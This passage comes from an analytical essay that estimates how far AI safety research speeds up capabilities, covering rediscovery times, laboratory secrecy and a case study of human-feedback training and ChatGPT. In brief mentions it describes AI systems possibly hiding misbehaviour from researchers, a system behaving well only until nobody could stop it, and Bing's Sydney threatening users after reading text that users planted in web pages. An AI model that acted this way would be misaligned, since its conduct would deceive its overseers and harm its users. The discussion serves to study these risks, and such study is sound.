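This kind of influence requires knowing something that capability researchers don't, and there is probably less of that knowledge now than there used to be. According to Chan and colleagues, Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that one was a few years away. Laboratory leaders with those plans don't need to learn from a safety paper that AI might improve AI. But they may not know, for example, which kinds of training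 produce reliable long-term planning, and a safety researcher who studies that question closely could find out first. An *e* of 30% therefore seems reasonable for routine safety work in 2026 but may be too low for research on how advanced systems will function.

### When AI systems do more of the research

As AI systems take over research tasks, the number of human safety researchers becomes a poorer guide to their share of the effort. Suppose a field has 100 capability researchers, ten safety researchers, and AI agents that do as much capability work as 900 more people. If the safety researchers have no agents, their side effects still amount to the work of three people, but capability work now totals that of 1,000 people instead of 100. At the same *k*, the speed-up falls from 0.9% to 0.09%. If the safety researchers have agents in the same proportion as the capability researchers, and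 the agents' work has side effects at the same rate, the speed-up stays at 0.9%.

The important quantity is then the share of a laboratory's compute that each research team receives. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how compute is distributed across research activities, and surveying staff to see whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams as much as that of pre-training teams. They consider it unclear whether the gains differ, but suggest that safety research may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour. If so, capability teams would gain more from the same agents, and the safety teams' share of progress would fall. Side effects would then matter relatively less, but for the unwelcome reason that AI had accelerated safety research less than capability research.

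Automation could also raise *e*. A technique in a safety paper has no direct effect until someone at a laboratory notices, adapts and tests it. Busy researchers presumably ignore many published ideas that would have helped them a little. AI systems can reduce the work of finding these ideas. In a 2025 experiment described by Chan and colleagues, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would perform better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. A laboratory could use such predictions to sort through thousands of papers before running any experiments.

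Laboratories would probably get more out of safety papers if AI systems also made the experiments themselves cheaper, though the 2025 result does not show that they already get more. Suppose a method has a 1% chance of producing a gain worth $10 million to a laboratory, so testing it is worth $100,000 on average. If a test costs $150,000, the laboratory should ignore the method, but if AI systems halved that cost to $75,000, the test would be worthwhile. If cheaper testing tripled the number of incidental improvements laboratories picked up from safety papers, *e* would rise from 30% to 90% and the speed-up from 0.9% to 2.7%.

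The increase would probably be smaller than that. Laboratories would use the same agents to test ideas from every other source, including the agents' own, so ideas from safety papers would get only part of the compute. Agents that search widely would also find many of the same techniques without the papers, which would shorten the rediscovery time.

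## When frontier laboratories already have the technique

A safety paper can advance the frontier directly only if a leading laboratory learns something usable from it. Safety researchers often assume that the leading laboratories will learn nothing, because they have far more staff and compute than an academic group and have probably already tried the idea. That assumption covers several situations, and the size of the frontier gain differs between them.

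If effective compute grows 41x a year, in line with the trend, a method that doubles it would advance a laboratory that had nothing like it by 68 days.

### From no gain to the full gain

If a frontier laboratory already uses a paper's method, the frontier gain is zero. The paper may still save the laboratory's engineers a little work, for example by reporting an experiment they had not run, but it does not bring the next capability level noticeably closer.

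The gain is also small if the laboratory has a good substitute, because it gains only the improvement over its present method. If that method multiplies effective compute by 1.9 and the published one by 2, switching is worth about 5%, or 5 days instead of 68. Christiano used a version of this argument to defend human-feedback training, saying that imitation learning worked nearly as well. The argument doesn't apply to two methods that solve different problems, since a laboratory can usually adopt both.

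Publication saves a laboratory at most the time it would have needed to find the method on its own. If its researchers were three weeks away, the gain falls from 68 days to 21. They may well have had the idea already, as one of fifty experiments waiting for compute, and a published success would lead them to run that one first.

The effect of a paper also depends on the laboratory's training schedule. Suppose a laboratory starts a training run every three months and can change its recipe only between runs. A method published just after one run begins cannot be used until the next. If the laboratory's own researchers would have found the method two months later, it would have gone into that same run, so the paper makes no difference. If they would have needed four months, they would have missed that run, and the paper puts the method into use three months sooner. That is long enough for some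 capability levels to arrive the full 68 days early.

Adopting a method can also waste more compute than it saves. Engineers tune training software to particular chips, and a new method can disrupt that tuning. If a laboratory's chips run at 60% of their theoretical speed, a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 5% that lowers this figure to 55% makes the training run take about 4% longer. The frontier gain is then zero, though it may rise later. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A 2019 change to the Transformer greatly reduced the memory it needed for long texts but made the model somewhat worse. Later variants recovered most of the lost quality while keeping the memory savings. A safety technique that isn't worth adopting today could become worthwhile in the same way, once someone else has done the engineering.

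Only a laboratory that has missed the method, and would have gone on missing it for at least 68 days, gets the full gain.

These cases describe one laboratory, but several work near the frontier, and a paper can advance the frontier even if the leader already uses the method. Suppose laboratory A uses it in secret and has 800 units of effective compute, while laboratory B lacks it and has 600. If the paper doubles B's effective compute to 1,200, the best available rises from 800 to 1,200, about 40 days of progress. If B had started at 300, it would have reached only 600, and the frontier would have stayed at 800. An author who hears that "the leading laboratory already does this" should therefore ask whether its closest competitors do too.

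### How soon others find the same thing

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which two computer scientists proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of *n* on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with *n*. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) on 16 October, with no human input and about 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's model found its own refutation the same day.

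The rediscovery time was therefore less than a day, although the question had been open for 27 years. How long a problem has been open is evidently a poor guide to how far the first solver is ahead of the second. Both companies' models had probably become strong enough to solve it at about the same time. If so, one company could have kept its proof secret without delaying the refutation.

Separate groups can now also use the same model. Scientific American described a case in July 2026 in which two research efforts used the same AI model to help produce proofs about unclonable encryption, a branch of quantum cryptography, almost simultaneously. A researcher told the magazine that when someone mentions an open problem, people now first check whether GPT can solve it.

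Both examples probably make rediscovery look faster than it would be for a typical safety technique. Everyone in the field knew the 3-SAT question, and researchers can recognise a correct answer, but a safety paper often contributes the question itself. An AI system that can solve any clearly stated problem won't find a new training method until someone, or some other system, thinks to ask for it.

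Even so, separate groups sometimes take up the same unusual question at the same time. In 2023 two groups developed ways to steer a language model by changing its internal activity while it runs. One method, inference-time intervention, uses many examples to find directions in that activity associated with true statements, then shifts the activity along them as the model answers. The other, activation addition, gets its direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The groups published within a month of each other, in May and June. If either had not published, a similar technique would have been public a few weeks later at most. But both groups were already studying the insides of models, so the timing doesn't show that a product team at a frontier laboratory was about to have the same idea.

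Reasoning models better indicate how fast the laboratories themselves move. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It hid the model's raw reasoning and published little about the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days after the o1 preview, and Google followed 98 days after it. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, DeepSeek published the parameters of its finished model, R1, with a paper describing the method.

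*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though reasoning models also cost much more to run. On the trend of 41x a year, a tenfold gain would take more than seven months, but competitors had their own reasoning models within two to four months.

However, these dates only show how long it took to copy the approach. Competitors knew from OpenAI's announcement that it worked, which is often the most useful thing to know, and without the announcement they might have taken much longer. DeepSeek was also building on its own work, since in February 2024 it had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. For a safety author estimating what would happen without publication, two to four months is the time a capable laboratory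 needs once it is convinced that an approach works. The full estimate also includes the time it would take to become convinced.

### Gains that laboratories missed

Developers have also overlooked substantial gains for years. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between training a larger model and training a smaller one on more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended making the model about 5.5 times as large and using about 1.8 times as much text for every tenfold increase in compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same training compute.

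The older rule's error grows with scale. If the two rules agree at some amount of compute, then at 1,000 times that amount the older rule makes the model about five times too large and gives it about a fifth of the text it should have. Gundlach and colleagues used the two formulas to estimate that, at the scale of 2023 models (about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations), switching to the newer rule cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 3.7. They assume that developers had followed the older rule, and acknowledge that for many models outsiders don't know what training recipe the developer used.

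By the older estimate of progress, 12.3x a year including compute, a gain of 3.7x is worth about six months. A safety researcher who had corrected the rule in 2020 might have moved AI forward by less than that, because the models of 2020 were often smaller and had less to gain. Byrnes suggests that the correction took so long because the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and that researchers found it fairly soon after it began to matter. Finding it was also expensive, since it meant training many large models with different amounts of text. Byrnes offers this as a guess and claims no expertise in training language models, but it fits the formulas, which diverge only beyond the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested.

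If Byrnes is right, the large mistakes that survive longest at frontier laboratories tend to be those that only large, expensive experiments would expose. Most safety researchers outside those laboratories couldn't afford such experiments, so they wouldn't find the mistakes even by accident. But researchers can also publish an important method without recognizing its importance, because, as Gundlach and colleagues warn, some improvements look modest in small experiments and become large only with much more compute. A safety team might measure a gain of 5% on a small model and reasonably call it negligible, when a laboratory with 10,000 times the compute would find a gain of 50%. Laboratories can make the same error and ignore the paper, in which case it has no effect until someone tests the method at scale.

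An outside group with modest resources can find a large gain that others have neglected. In 2022, a group mainly at Stanford published FlashAttention, which reorganises part of the Transformer's calculation so that chips spend less time moving data in and out of memory. Byrnes reports that it apparently made training up to three times as fast, depending on the setup. The Transformer was five years old by then, and every leading developer had a financial reason to make it run faster. However, nobody has established how many laboratories already had private software that did much the same.

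Conjecture gave chain-of-thought prompting as its example of a neglected gain, and said the technique took a few years to spread beyond the circle around AI Dungeon. It cites no source for this, and public dates suggest a shorter delay. AI Dungeon released a GPT-3 version in July 2020. Its earlier version ran on GPT-2, which was probably too weak for the technique to help much. In January 2022, Google researchers published the paper that named chain-of-thought prompting, so the gap was about 18 months at most.

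In October 2021, some months before Google's paper, OpenAI published experiments in which it trained GPT-3 models on step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. So at least one frontier laboratory already knew that written-out reasoning was useful, even if it hadn't noticed how much a prompt alone could do. The example still somewhat supports Conjecture, because anyone with access to GPT-3 could have tested the trick in an afternoon, but it took more than a year to become common knowledge.

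### Is the market for research ideas efficient?

These examples reflect a disagreement about how thoroughly laboratories search for improvements. Conjecture compared research to a market and argued that markets approach efficiency only under heavy competition, when people with the relevant information put effort into making them efficient. If laboratories search thoroughly, they would soon find a useful idea themselves, so a safety researcher who publishes it speeds up capabilities only slightly. If they don't, publishing may give others the idea years before they would have found it, even if it seemed obvious to the researcher.

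By Conjecture's own test, research has become much more efficient since early 2023. Several companies now compete at the frontier, and the best open-weight model is only about three months behind them. The essay's arguments are also in tension. Conjecture says arguments for advancing AI deserve extra scrutiny because capability work has far stronger incentives behind it than alignment does, including venture capital, papers, prestige and benchmark records. People who respond to those incentives should also be looking hard for easy improvements, which makes such improvements less likely to be neglected for long.

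But incentives concentrate effort on familiar methods. A company under pressure to lead a benchmark next month will try many variations on what already works, and its competitors will try the same ones, so they will rediscover adjustments to existing methods sooner. This pressure may do little to speed the rediscovery of an idea that looks unpromising for its first six months, or that comes from a topic product teams don't follow.

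Competition also makes laboratories more secretive, which reduces efficiency. When leading companies published most of their methods, a method had to be discovered only once. Now each company has to find it independently, hire someone who knows it or work it out from a competitor's product. More people are searching, but because they share less, a public paper can inform more laboratories than it otherwise would. Competition has probably shortened the time until *some* leading laboratory finds a given method, but its effect on the time until *all* of them have it is less clear. The frontier can depend on how long that takes, as with laboratories A and B.

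Byrnes describes a related, older dispute. One side, which Byrnes loosely associates with Christiano, holds that people working on a machine-learning task quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other side expects a very large number of improvements that would take thousands of person-years to find and would together raise efficiency by several orders of magnitude. Byrnes leans towards the first side and guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the correction of Kaplan's rule, changes to the core learning algorithm have made training at most about ten times more efficient since 2018, or roughly 30% a year.

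A short list of discovered improvements is only limited evidence that few exist, because the list would also be short if researchers had overlooked many. Byrnes doesn't consider the history strong evidence, and also leaves out changes of approach, where people do something different instead of doing the same thing more efficiently. Human-feedback training and long reasoning were such changes, and safety researchers are perhaps more likely to produce another than to find a better optimiser.

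The second side's view isn't necessarily alarming either. If the undiscovered improvements would take thousands of person-years to find and add up to a few factors of ten, most of them must be small. A safety paper could then easily contain an improvement that nobody else would have found for years but that is still worth only a few days of progress.

### What outsiders cannot see

An author usually can't find out which case applies, because laboratories no longer describe their methods in much detail. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A literature search in December 2026 could therefore miss a strategic paper that DeepMind had finished in July.

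The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a small example of the same problem. Between 16 and 26 October, two companies had an algorithm that was not in the public literature. A mathematician who found it independently on 20 October would have had good reason to think it was new. This gap lasted only ten days, and both companies wanted the credit. They have no such motive to announce a training method that makes their next model cheaper.

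Frontier laboratories keep some of their methods secret, so the lack of a published paper on a technique is weak evidence that they don't have it. Publication is much stronger evidence that they know about it, because they can read everything that academics and open-weight developers publish. Once DeepSeek or a university group has described a technique clearly, frontier laboratories are unlikely to learn much from a later safety paper that uses it.

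Without inside knowledge, an author can still weigh the cases by their probability. Suppose the author of a paper with a twofold gain guesses that there is a 60% chance that every laboratory near the frontier already has the method or an equally good substitute. The author gives a further 20% to their finding it in 30 days, 10% to adoption costing too much and 10% to their having missed it altogether. The expected shift is then

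0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 68 = 12.8 days

This is about a fifth of the full 68 days, and more than half of it comes from the one-in-ten chance that everyone has missed the method. With the same probabilities, a method with a 5% gain has an expected shift of 1.5 days out of a possible 5. The 30-day wait doesn't reduce a gain this small, so arguing that others would soon have found the method helps the author little. The author has to argue that they already have it or wouldn't use it.

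These probabilities are invented, and an author's own guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Asking laboratory employees might improve the guess, but confidentiality agreements often prevent them from answering, and asking about an unpublished method can reveal it.

Safety teams inside a frontier laboratory are in a different position. Their employer can use a result as soon as the team has it, so it learns nothing from the published paper, except where colleagues first notice the result in print. Any frontier gain within the company comes from doing the research, and withholding the paper would not undo it. Publication only adds to what competitors know. Suppose a safety team's method doubles its employer's total from 800 units to 1,600, while a competitor has 600. Before publication, the competitor is 96 days behind. After adopting the published method, it has 1,200 units and is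 28 days behind, although the frontier has not moved.

Companies have a reason to avoid giving competitors that kind of help. If managers review safety papers before release, the published ones are likely to be those they expect to do little harm to the company's commercial lead, either because the capability gain is small or because they believe competitors already have it. Managers would therefore block some papers with large capability gains, but they would readily approve a method that every close competitor already uses, even if dozens of developers further behind had never heard of it.

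## Human-feedback training as a test case

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had 100 million monthly users by January, according to one estimate. The company had trained it with human feedback, a method its alignment researchers had worked on since 2017. The method is probably the strongest example of safety research speeding up AI. One of its inventors and one of his critics have each estimated the size of the speedup.

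### How the method works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, so a user who typed in a question might get more questions back instead of an answer. OpenAI changed this in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
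2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings.
3. The model from step 1 answered about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO then adjusted the model to raise its scores.

The reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a number *r*(*x*, *y*). The difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer answer *a* to answer *b*:

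P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Training adjusts *r* until the contractors' actual choices are as probable as possible. Step 3 then looks for a model π that maximises the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × log(π(*y*|*x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*))

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π<sub>0</sub> is the model from step 1. The second term penalizes moving away from π<sub>0</sub>, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates.

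### From robots to ChatGPT

Researchers had been training machines on human ratings and rankings for years before OpenAI took up the idea. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues cite about a dozen such papers and describe their contribution as scaling the approach up to modern neural networks. They showed people pairs of one-to-two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

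The motive for human-feedback training was alignment. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a robot for cleaning a table properly, and a system that maximises a bad formula may do something nobody wanted. Christiano and colleagues connected this difficulty to concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, gives a longer-term reason. He believed that the simplest plausible ways to align advanced AI involve people evaluating what it does and training it on those evaluations. He expected simple versions of this approach to have problems, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action, and because a system might behave well only until nobody could stop it. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little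 interest in these problems. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start trying to solve them.

A first attempt with language models in mid-2017 was not promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018, and the team completed its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and a follow-up paper improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe then led the work that produced InstructGPT. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection.

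### What the InstructGPT comparison measured

In the best-known result of the InstructGPT paper, contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. Customers had written many of the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but Ouyang and colleagues got nearly the same results when they repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself.

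The tuning also took little compute. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues estimated a lower share, 0.3%.

A preference score does not show that the small model was as capable as the large one. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports a simple test in which models had to remove offensive words from a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT succeeded 2.5% of the time. Human feedback had raised the small model's score only slightly, from 1.1%. The largest InstructGPT, which was the same size as GPT-3, scored 35.6%.

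The customers' requests help explain why contractors liked the small model anyway. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering. For much of this work, a model that does roughly what the user asked is better than a more knowledgeable one that ignores the request. On several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, human-feedback training made the model worse. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text into step 3.

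The contractors who judged the outputs agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and OpenAI asked just one contractor for most comparisons. The contractors also had to guess what the customer had wanted.

Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless wrote in March 2022 that, for their customers' tasks, investing in the alignment of existing models was then more cost-effective than training larger ones. They were telling the industry that the method was good value, whatever it did for raw ability.

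### Christiano's defence

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that human-feedback training was not yet very important to companies' revenue, because imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. He expected the method to matter more as models improved, but said other people would certainly have developed it by then. He also argued more generally that safety researchers account for a small share of progress.

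In a footnote he added much later, he made what he called a wild guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.2% to 0.5% of four years is about three to seven days.

This figure covers one person's work on both early language-model training and human feedback. The combined effect of everyone who worked on human feedback must be larger. If it was five times his, it would be about three weeks.

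A commenter objected that if others would have developed the method anyway, as the defence claims, then Christiano's work did no good either. Christiano replied that the main effect of almost any research is to make things happen sooner, and that this applies to benefits and harms alike. He is right, so a safety researcher can't use a short rediscovery time to dismiss the harm while claiming the full benefit. If others were a year behind, the work gave safety researchers at most an extra year to study the method's failures.

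Christiano doubts how much use they made of that time. He thinks the strongest argument against his own impact is that most of the follow-up work he had hoped for didn't work well with GPT-3 and only seemed to start working with later models. He had expected techniques such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to give interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need.

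He also argued that holding the method back would have gained less time than it seems, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster once they realized their mistake. In an October 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he guessed that if AI development slowed by a year at that point, half to two-thirds of that year would be lost again later.

### Habryka's case

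Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied in the comments to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka called human feedback the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and said that it had removed an obstacle to selling language models. It was also not obvious that others would have done the work. Apart from Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI, no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own human-feedback system in the 1.5 years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. (The gap was in fact nearly two and a half years, which helps Habryka's argument.)

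Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had an effect equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano called this unreasonable until it emerged that Habryka was counting investment very broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Christiano was probably happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5% of that total. He estimated that this would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that the ChatGPT release brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks.

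Habryka thought the money would do more harm than that, because much of it would go directly towards artificial general intelligence. Each dollar might count for three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly changed the race between companies. Habryka's own estimate was therefore 8 to 16 weeks.

A rough check using the conversion formula assumes that extra investment raises effective compute by the same percentage, and that effective compute grows 12.3x a year, as in the older estimate.

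| Assumption | Increase in effective compute | Calendar-time shift |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion at the average effect per dollar | 2% to 5% | 3 to 7 days |
| Each dollar counts 3 to 5 times | 6% to 25% | 8 to 33 days |

Christiano's range is therefore a little generous to his critic. Habryka's multiplier alone gives roughly one to five weeks, so the rest of the 8 to 16 weeks has to come from the race, which might have raised investment every year instead of once. The result also depends on total investment. One commenter thought Habryka's figure was inflated and that the major companies would invest closer to $50 billion between them, which would make $10 billion a much larger share.

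These estimates are for ChatGPT, and only some of its effect was due to human feedback. Habryka put the method's share at half or more, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that a ChatGPT trained to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. If that means the method's share was 10%, his estimate of one to four weeks falls to one to three days. So the disagreement depends about as much on the method's share as on the size of ChatGPT's effect.

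### Would imitation have been enough?

Ouyang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they compared the full method with several alternatives built on the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

| Alternative | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 without changes | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained on the contractors' demonstrations | 73% |
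| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

If imitation had worked as well as the full method, the figure for demonstrations would have been 50%. On the reward model's scale, a 73% preference corresponds to a lead of 1.0 point and an 85% preference to a lead of 1.7 points, so imitation achieved perhaps two-fifths of the total improvement. These numbers make it hard to defend the claim that imitation worked "nearly as well". The comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation, though, because the full method also used rankings for 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI could have paid the contractors to write more demonstrations instead.

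Christiano relied on a different comparison, between two models that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest, and had trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and PPO. He had seen tests that suggested a real but modest difference. A commenter who used the models most days agreed that the big improvement had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002.

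This comparison is weaker than it looks. Text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison shows what PPO adds but little about what the ratings add. Both models started from GPT-3.5, a better base model than GPT-3, which may account for much of the earlier improvement. OpenAI may also have used different data for each. Another commenter pointed out that average accuracy reveals little about how a model behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave, which is what a large company worries about before a launch.

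Habryka's best example was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which soon began threatening and insulting users, sometimes under the name Sydney. Habryka believed, based on another researcher's guess, that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without human-feedback training. If so, the next best method had produced an economically unviable product, and Microsoft would have to adopt human feedback to fix it.

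Sydney differs from ChatGPT in too many ways to serve as a natural experiment. Nobody outside the companies knew how Microsoft had trained it. It read web pages while it answered, and users deliberately planted text for it to find. It also repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had human-feedback training of this kind. This suggests that Microsoft had done the training badly. Microsoft's first remedy was to limit conversations to five turns, which is the sort of crude technique Christiano had in mind, though it made the product less useful.

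Sydney is still weak evidence for one part of Habryka's case. A commenter guessed that the choice between imitation and human feedback only modestly affects the quality of a model's good answers, and has more effect on how often the model avoids terrible ones. A company that wants to release a chatbot to the public cares a great deal about avoiding terrible answers.

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, said in a May 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that someone able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. He said this would have taken several rounds of people editing the model's answers and training it on the edited versions, which he called non-trivial. His account supports Christiano's claim that a substitute existed and Habryka's claim that it would have been difficult to use.

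### Who else would have built it

Christiano argued that Schulman's team would have built human-feedback training or something equally good without him. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 because they worked. Schulman's own account fits this. After building WebGPT, a question-answering system, he noticed that people always want to ask follow-up questions and decided the next version should hold a conversation.

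Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the method if Christiano had argued that it would speed up commercial AI. A better test would be a human-feedback team at an organisation that Christiano had not influenced.

The available examples don't quite pass this test. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022, so Habryka's statement that only OpenAI and Anthropic had such a system was too strong. But Irving, a senior author on the Sparrow paper, had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI's human-feedback team, and DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper.

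Google's LaMDA is a more independent example. In January 2022 its developers described a chatbot that wrote several possible replies and chose among them using scores learned from people's ratings. This gives some of the same benefit without reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues also list many earlier academic studies by other groups that used human feedback as a reward in dialogue, translation and story generation. The idea was clearly known, but few people were spending money on doing it well with a very large model.

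### The papers and the product launch

OpenAI had done the research itself, so withholding the 2017 and 2022 papers would not have changed ChatGPT much. Any acceleration through ChatGPT came from the research and the later decision to release a product.

The method and the product also had very different effects on the public. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 a few days before ChatGPT, and one commenter found the two roughly equal in quality. Developers noticed text-davinci-003, but it caused no race between Google and Microsoft. Schulman thought an instruction-following model from about that time would have come decently close to ChatGPT with a chat interface. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact mostly to a free and easy interface that suddenly showed people how far language models had come. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT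 was built* that OpenAI hadn't wanted to oversell it as a big fundamental advance.

An easy interface was not enough either. According to techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), OpenAI's team was nervous because Facebook had just taken its Galactica bot offline after it generated false research. OpenAI could risk a public launch partly because its model behaved tolerably well, due in large part to human feedback.

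The team also considered waiting for GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022. Christiano thinks there is a reasonable chance that GPT-4 would have caused the sensation if ChatGPT had not. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have brought in the same extra $10 billion a year, ChatGPT's launch only moved that spending forward by 104 days, adding about $2.8 billion.

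That calculation applies only to the launch decision. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 with human feedback, so without the method, GPT-4 might not have been ready for the public in March either. The delay would then have lasted until OpenAI or someone else had a good enough substitute.

### What the later substitutes show

Developers now have several alternatives to reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* proposed one in April 2022, in which people comment on an answer, the model revises it, and developers train the model on the best revisions. In May 2023, researchers at Meta and elsewhere trained a 65-billion-parameter model called LIMA on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases. The two models had different base models, so this isn't a clean comparison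 of methods, but it shows that imitation alone could produce a good assistant within six months of ChatGPT's release.

Also in May 2023, a group at Stanford published direct preference optimization, which removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The group started from the quantity that step 3 maximises. For any reward *r*, the best possible model is known exactly:

π(*y*|*x*) ∝ π<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*) × e<sup>*r*(*x*, *y*)/β</sup>

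Solving for *r* gives β × log(π(*y*|*x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(β × log(π(*a*|*x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*a*|*x*)) − β × log(π(*b*|*x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*b*|*x*)))

Developers can therefore fit the model directly to people's choices with ordinary training software.

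Other substitutes replace the people who give the feedback. In December 2022 Anthropic described training in which an AI system compares answers according to written principles, and its choices replace many human ones. Christiano says he and others had discussed something like this earlier. For mathematics and programming, developers can train without human or AI judgments, because a computer can check the final answer or run the code. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning largely on rewards from such checks.

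These methods make it very likely that some way of turning language models into usable assistants would eventually have been found. They are weaker evidence that it would have been found soon. The Stanford group built on the earlier work, since it derived direct preference optimization from the human-feedback objective and still needed people's comparisons. Anthropic also had a link to that work, as its founders included Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2017 paper. Direct preference optimization suggests that the field searches rather slowly, because its derivation takes a few lines and nobody published it for almost six years after the 2017 paper.

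Of the substitutes for human feedback, checkable rewards depend least on human-feedback research. Researchers had trained game-playing systems on wins and losses long before 2017, and somebody would surely have tried a similar method on mathematics problems. But a program that checks answers can't determine whether a reply is tactful or whether a summary leaves out the main point, so checkable rewards would not have replaced human feedback in ChatGPT.

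LaMDA's use of ratings and Schulman's account of repeated imitation suggest that a commercially adequate substitute for human-feedback training was several months to two years away. Given that range, Christiano's estimate that his own part accelerated AI by a few days is believable, and so is an acceleration of several weeks from the method as a whole. Habryka's higher estimates require both a delay close to two years and a lasting effect from the race between companies.

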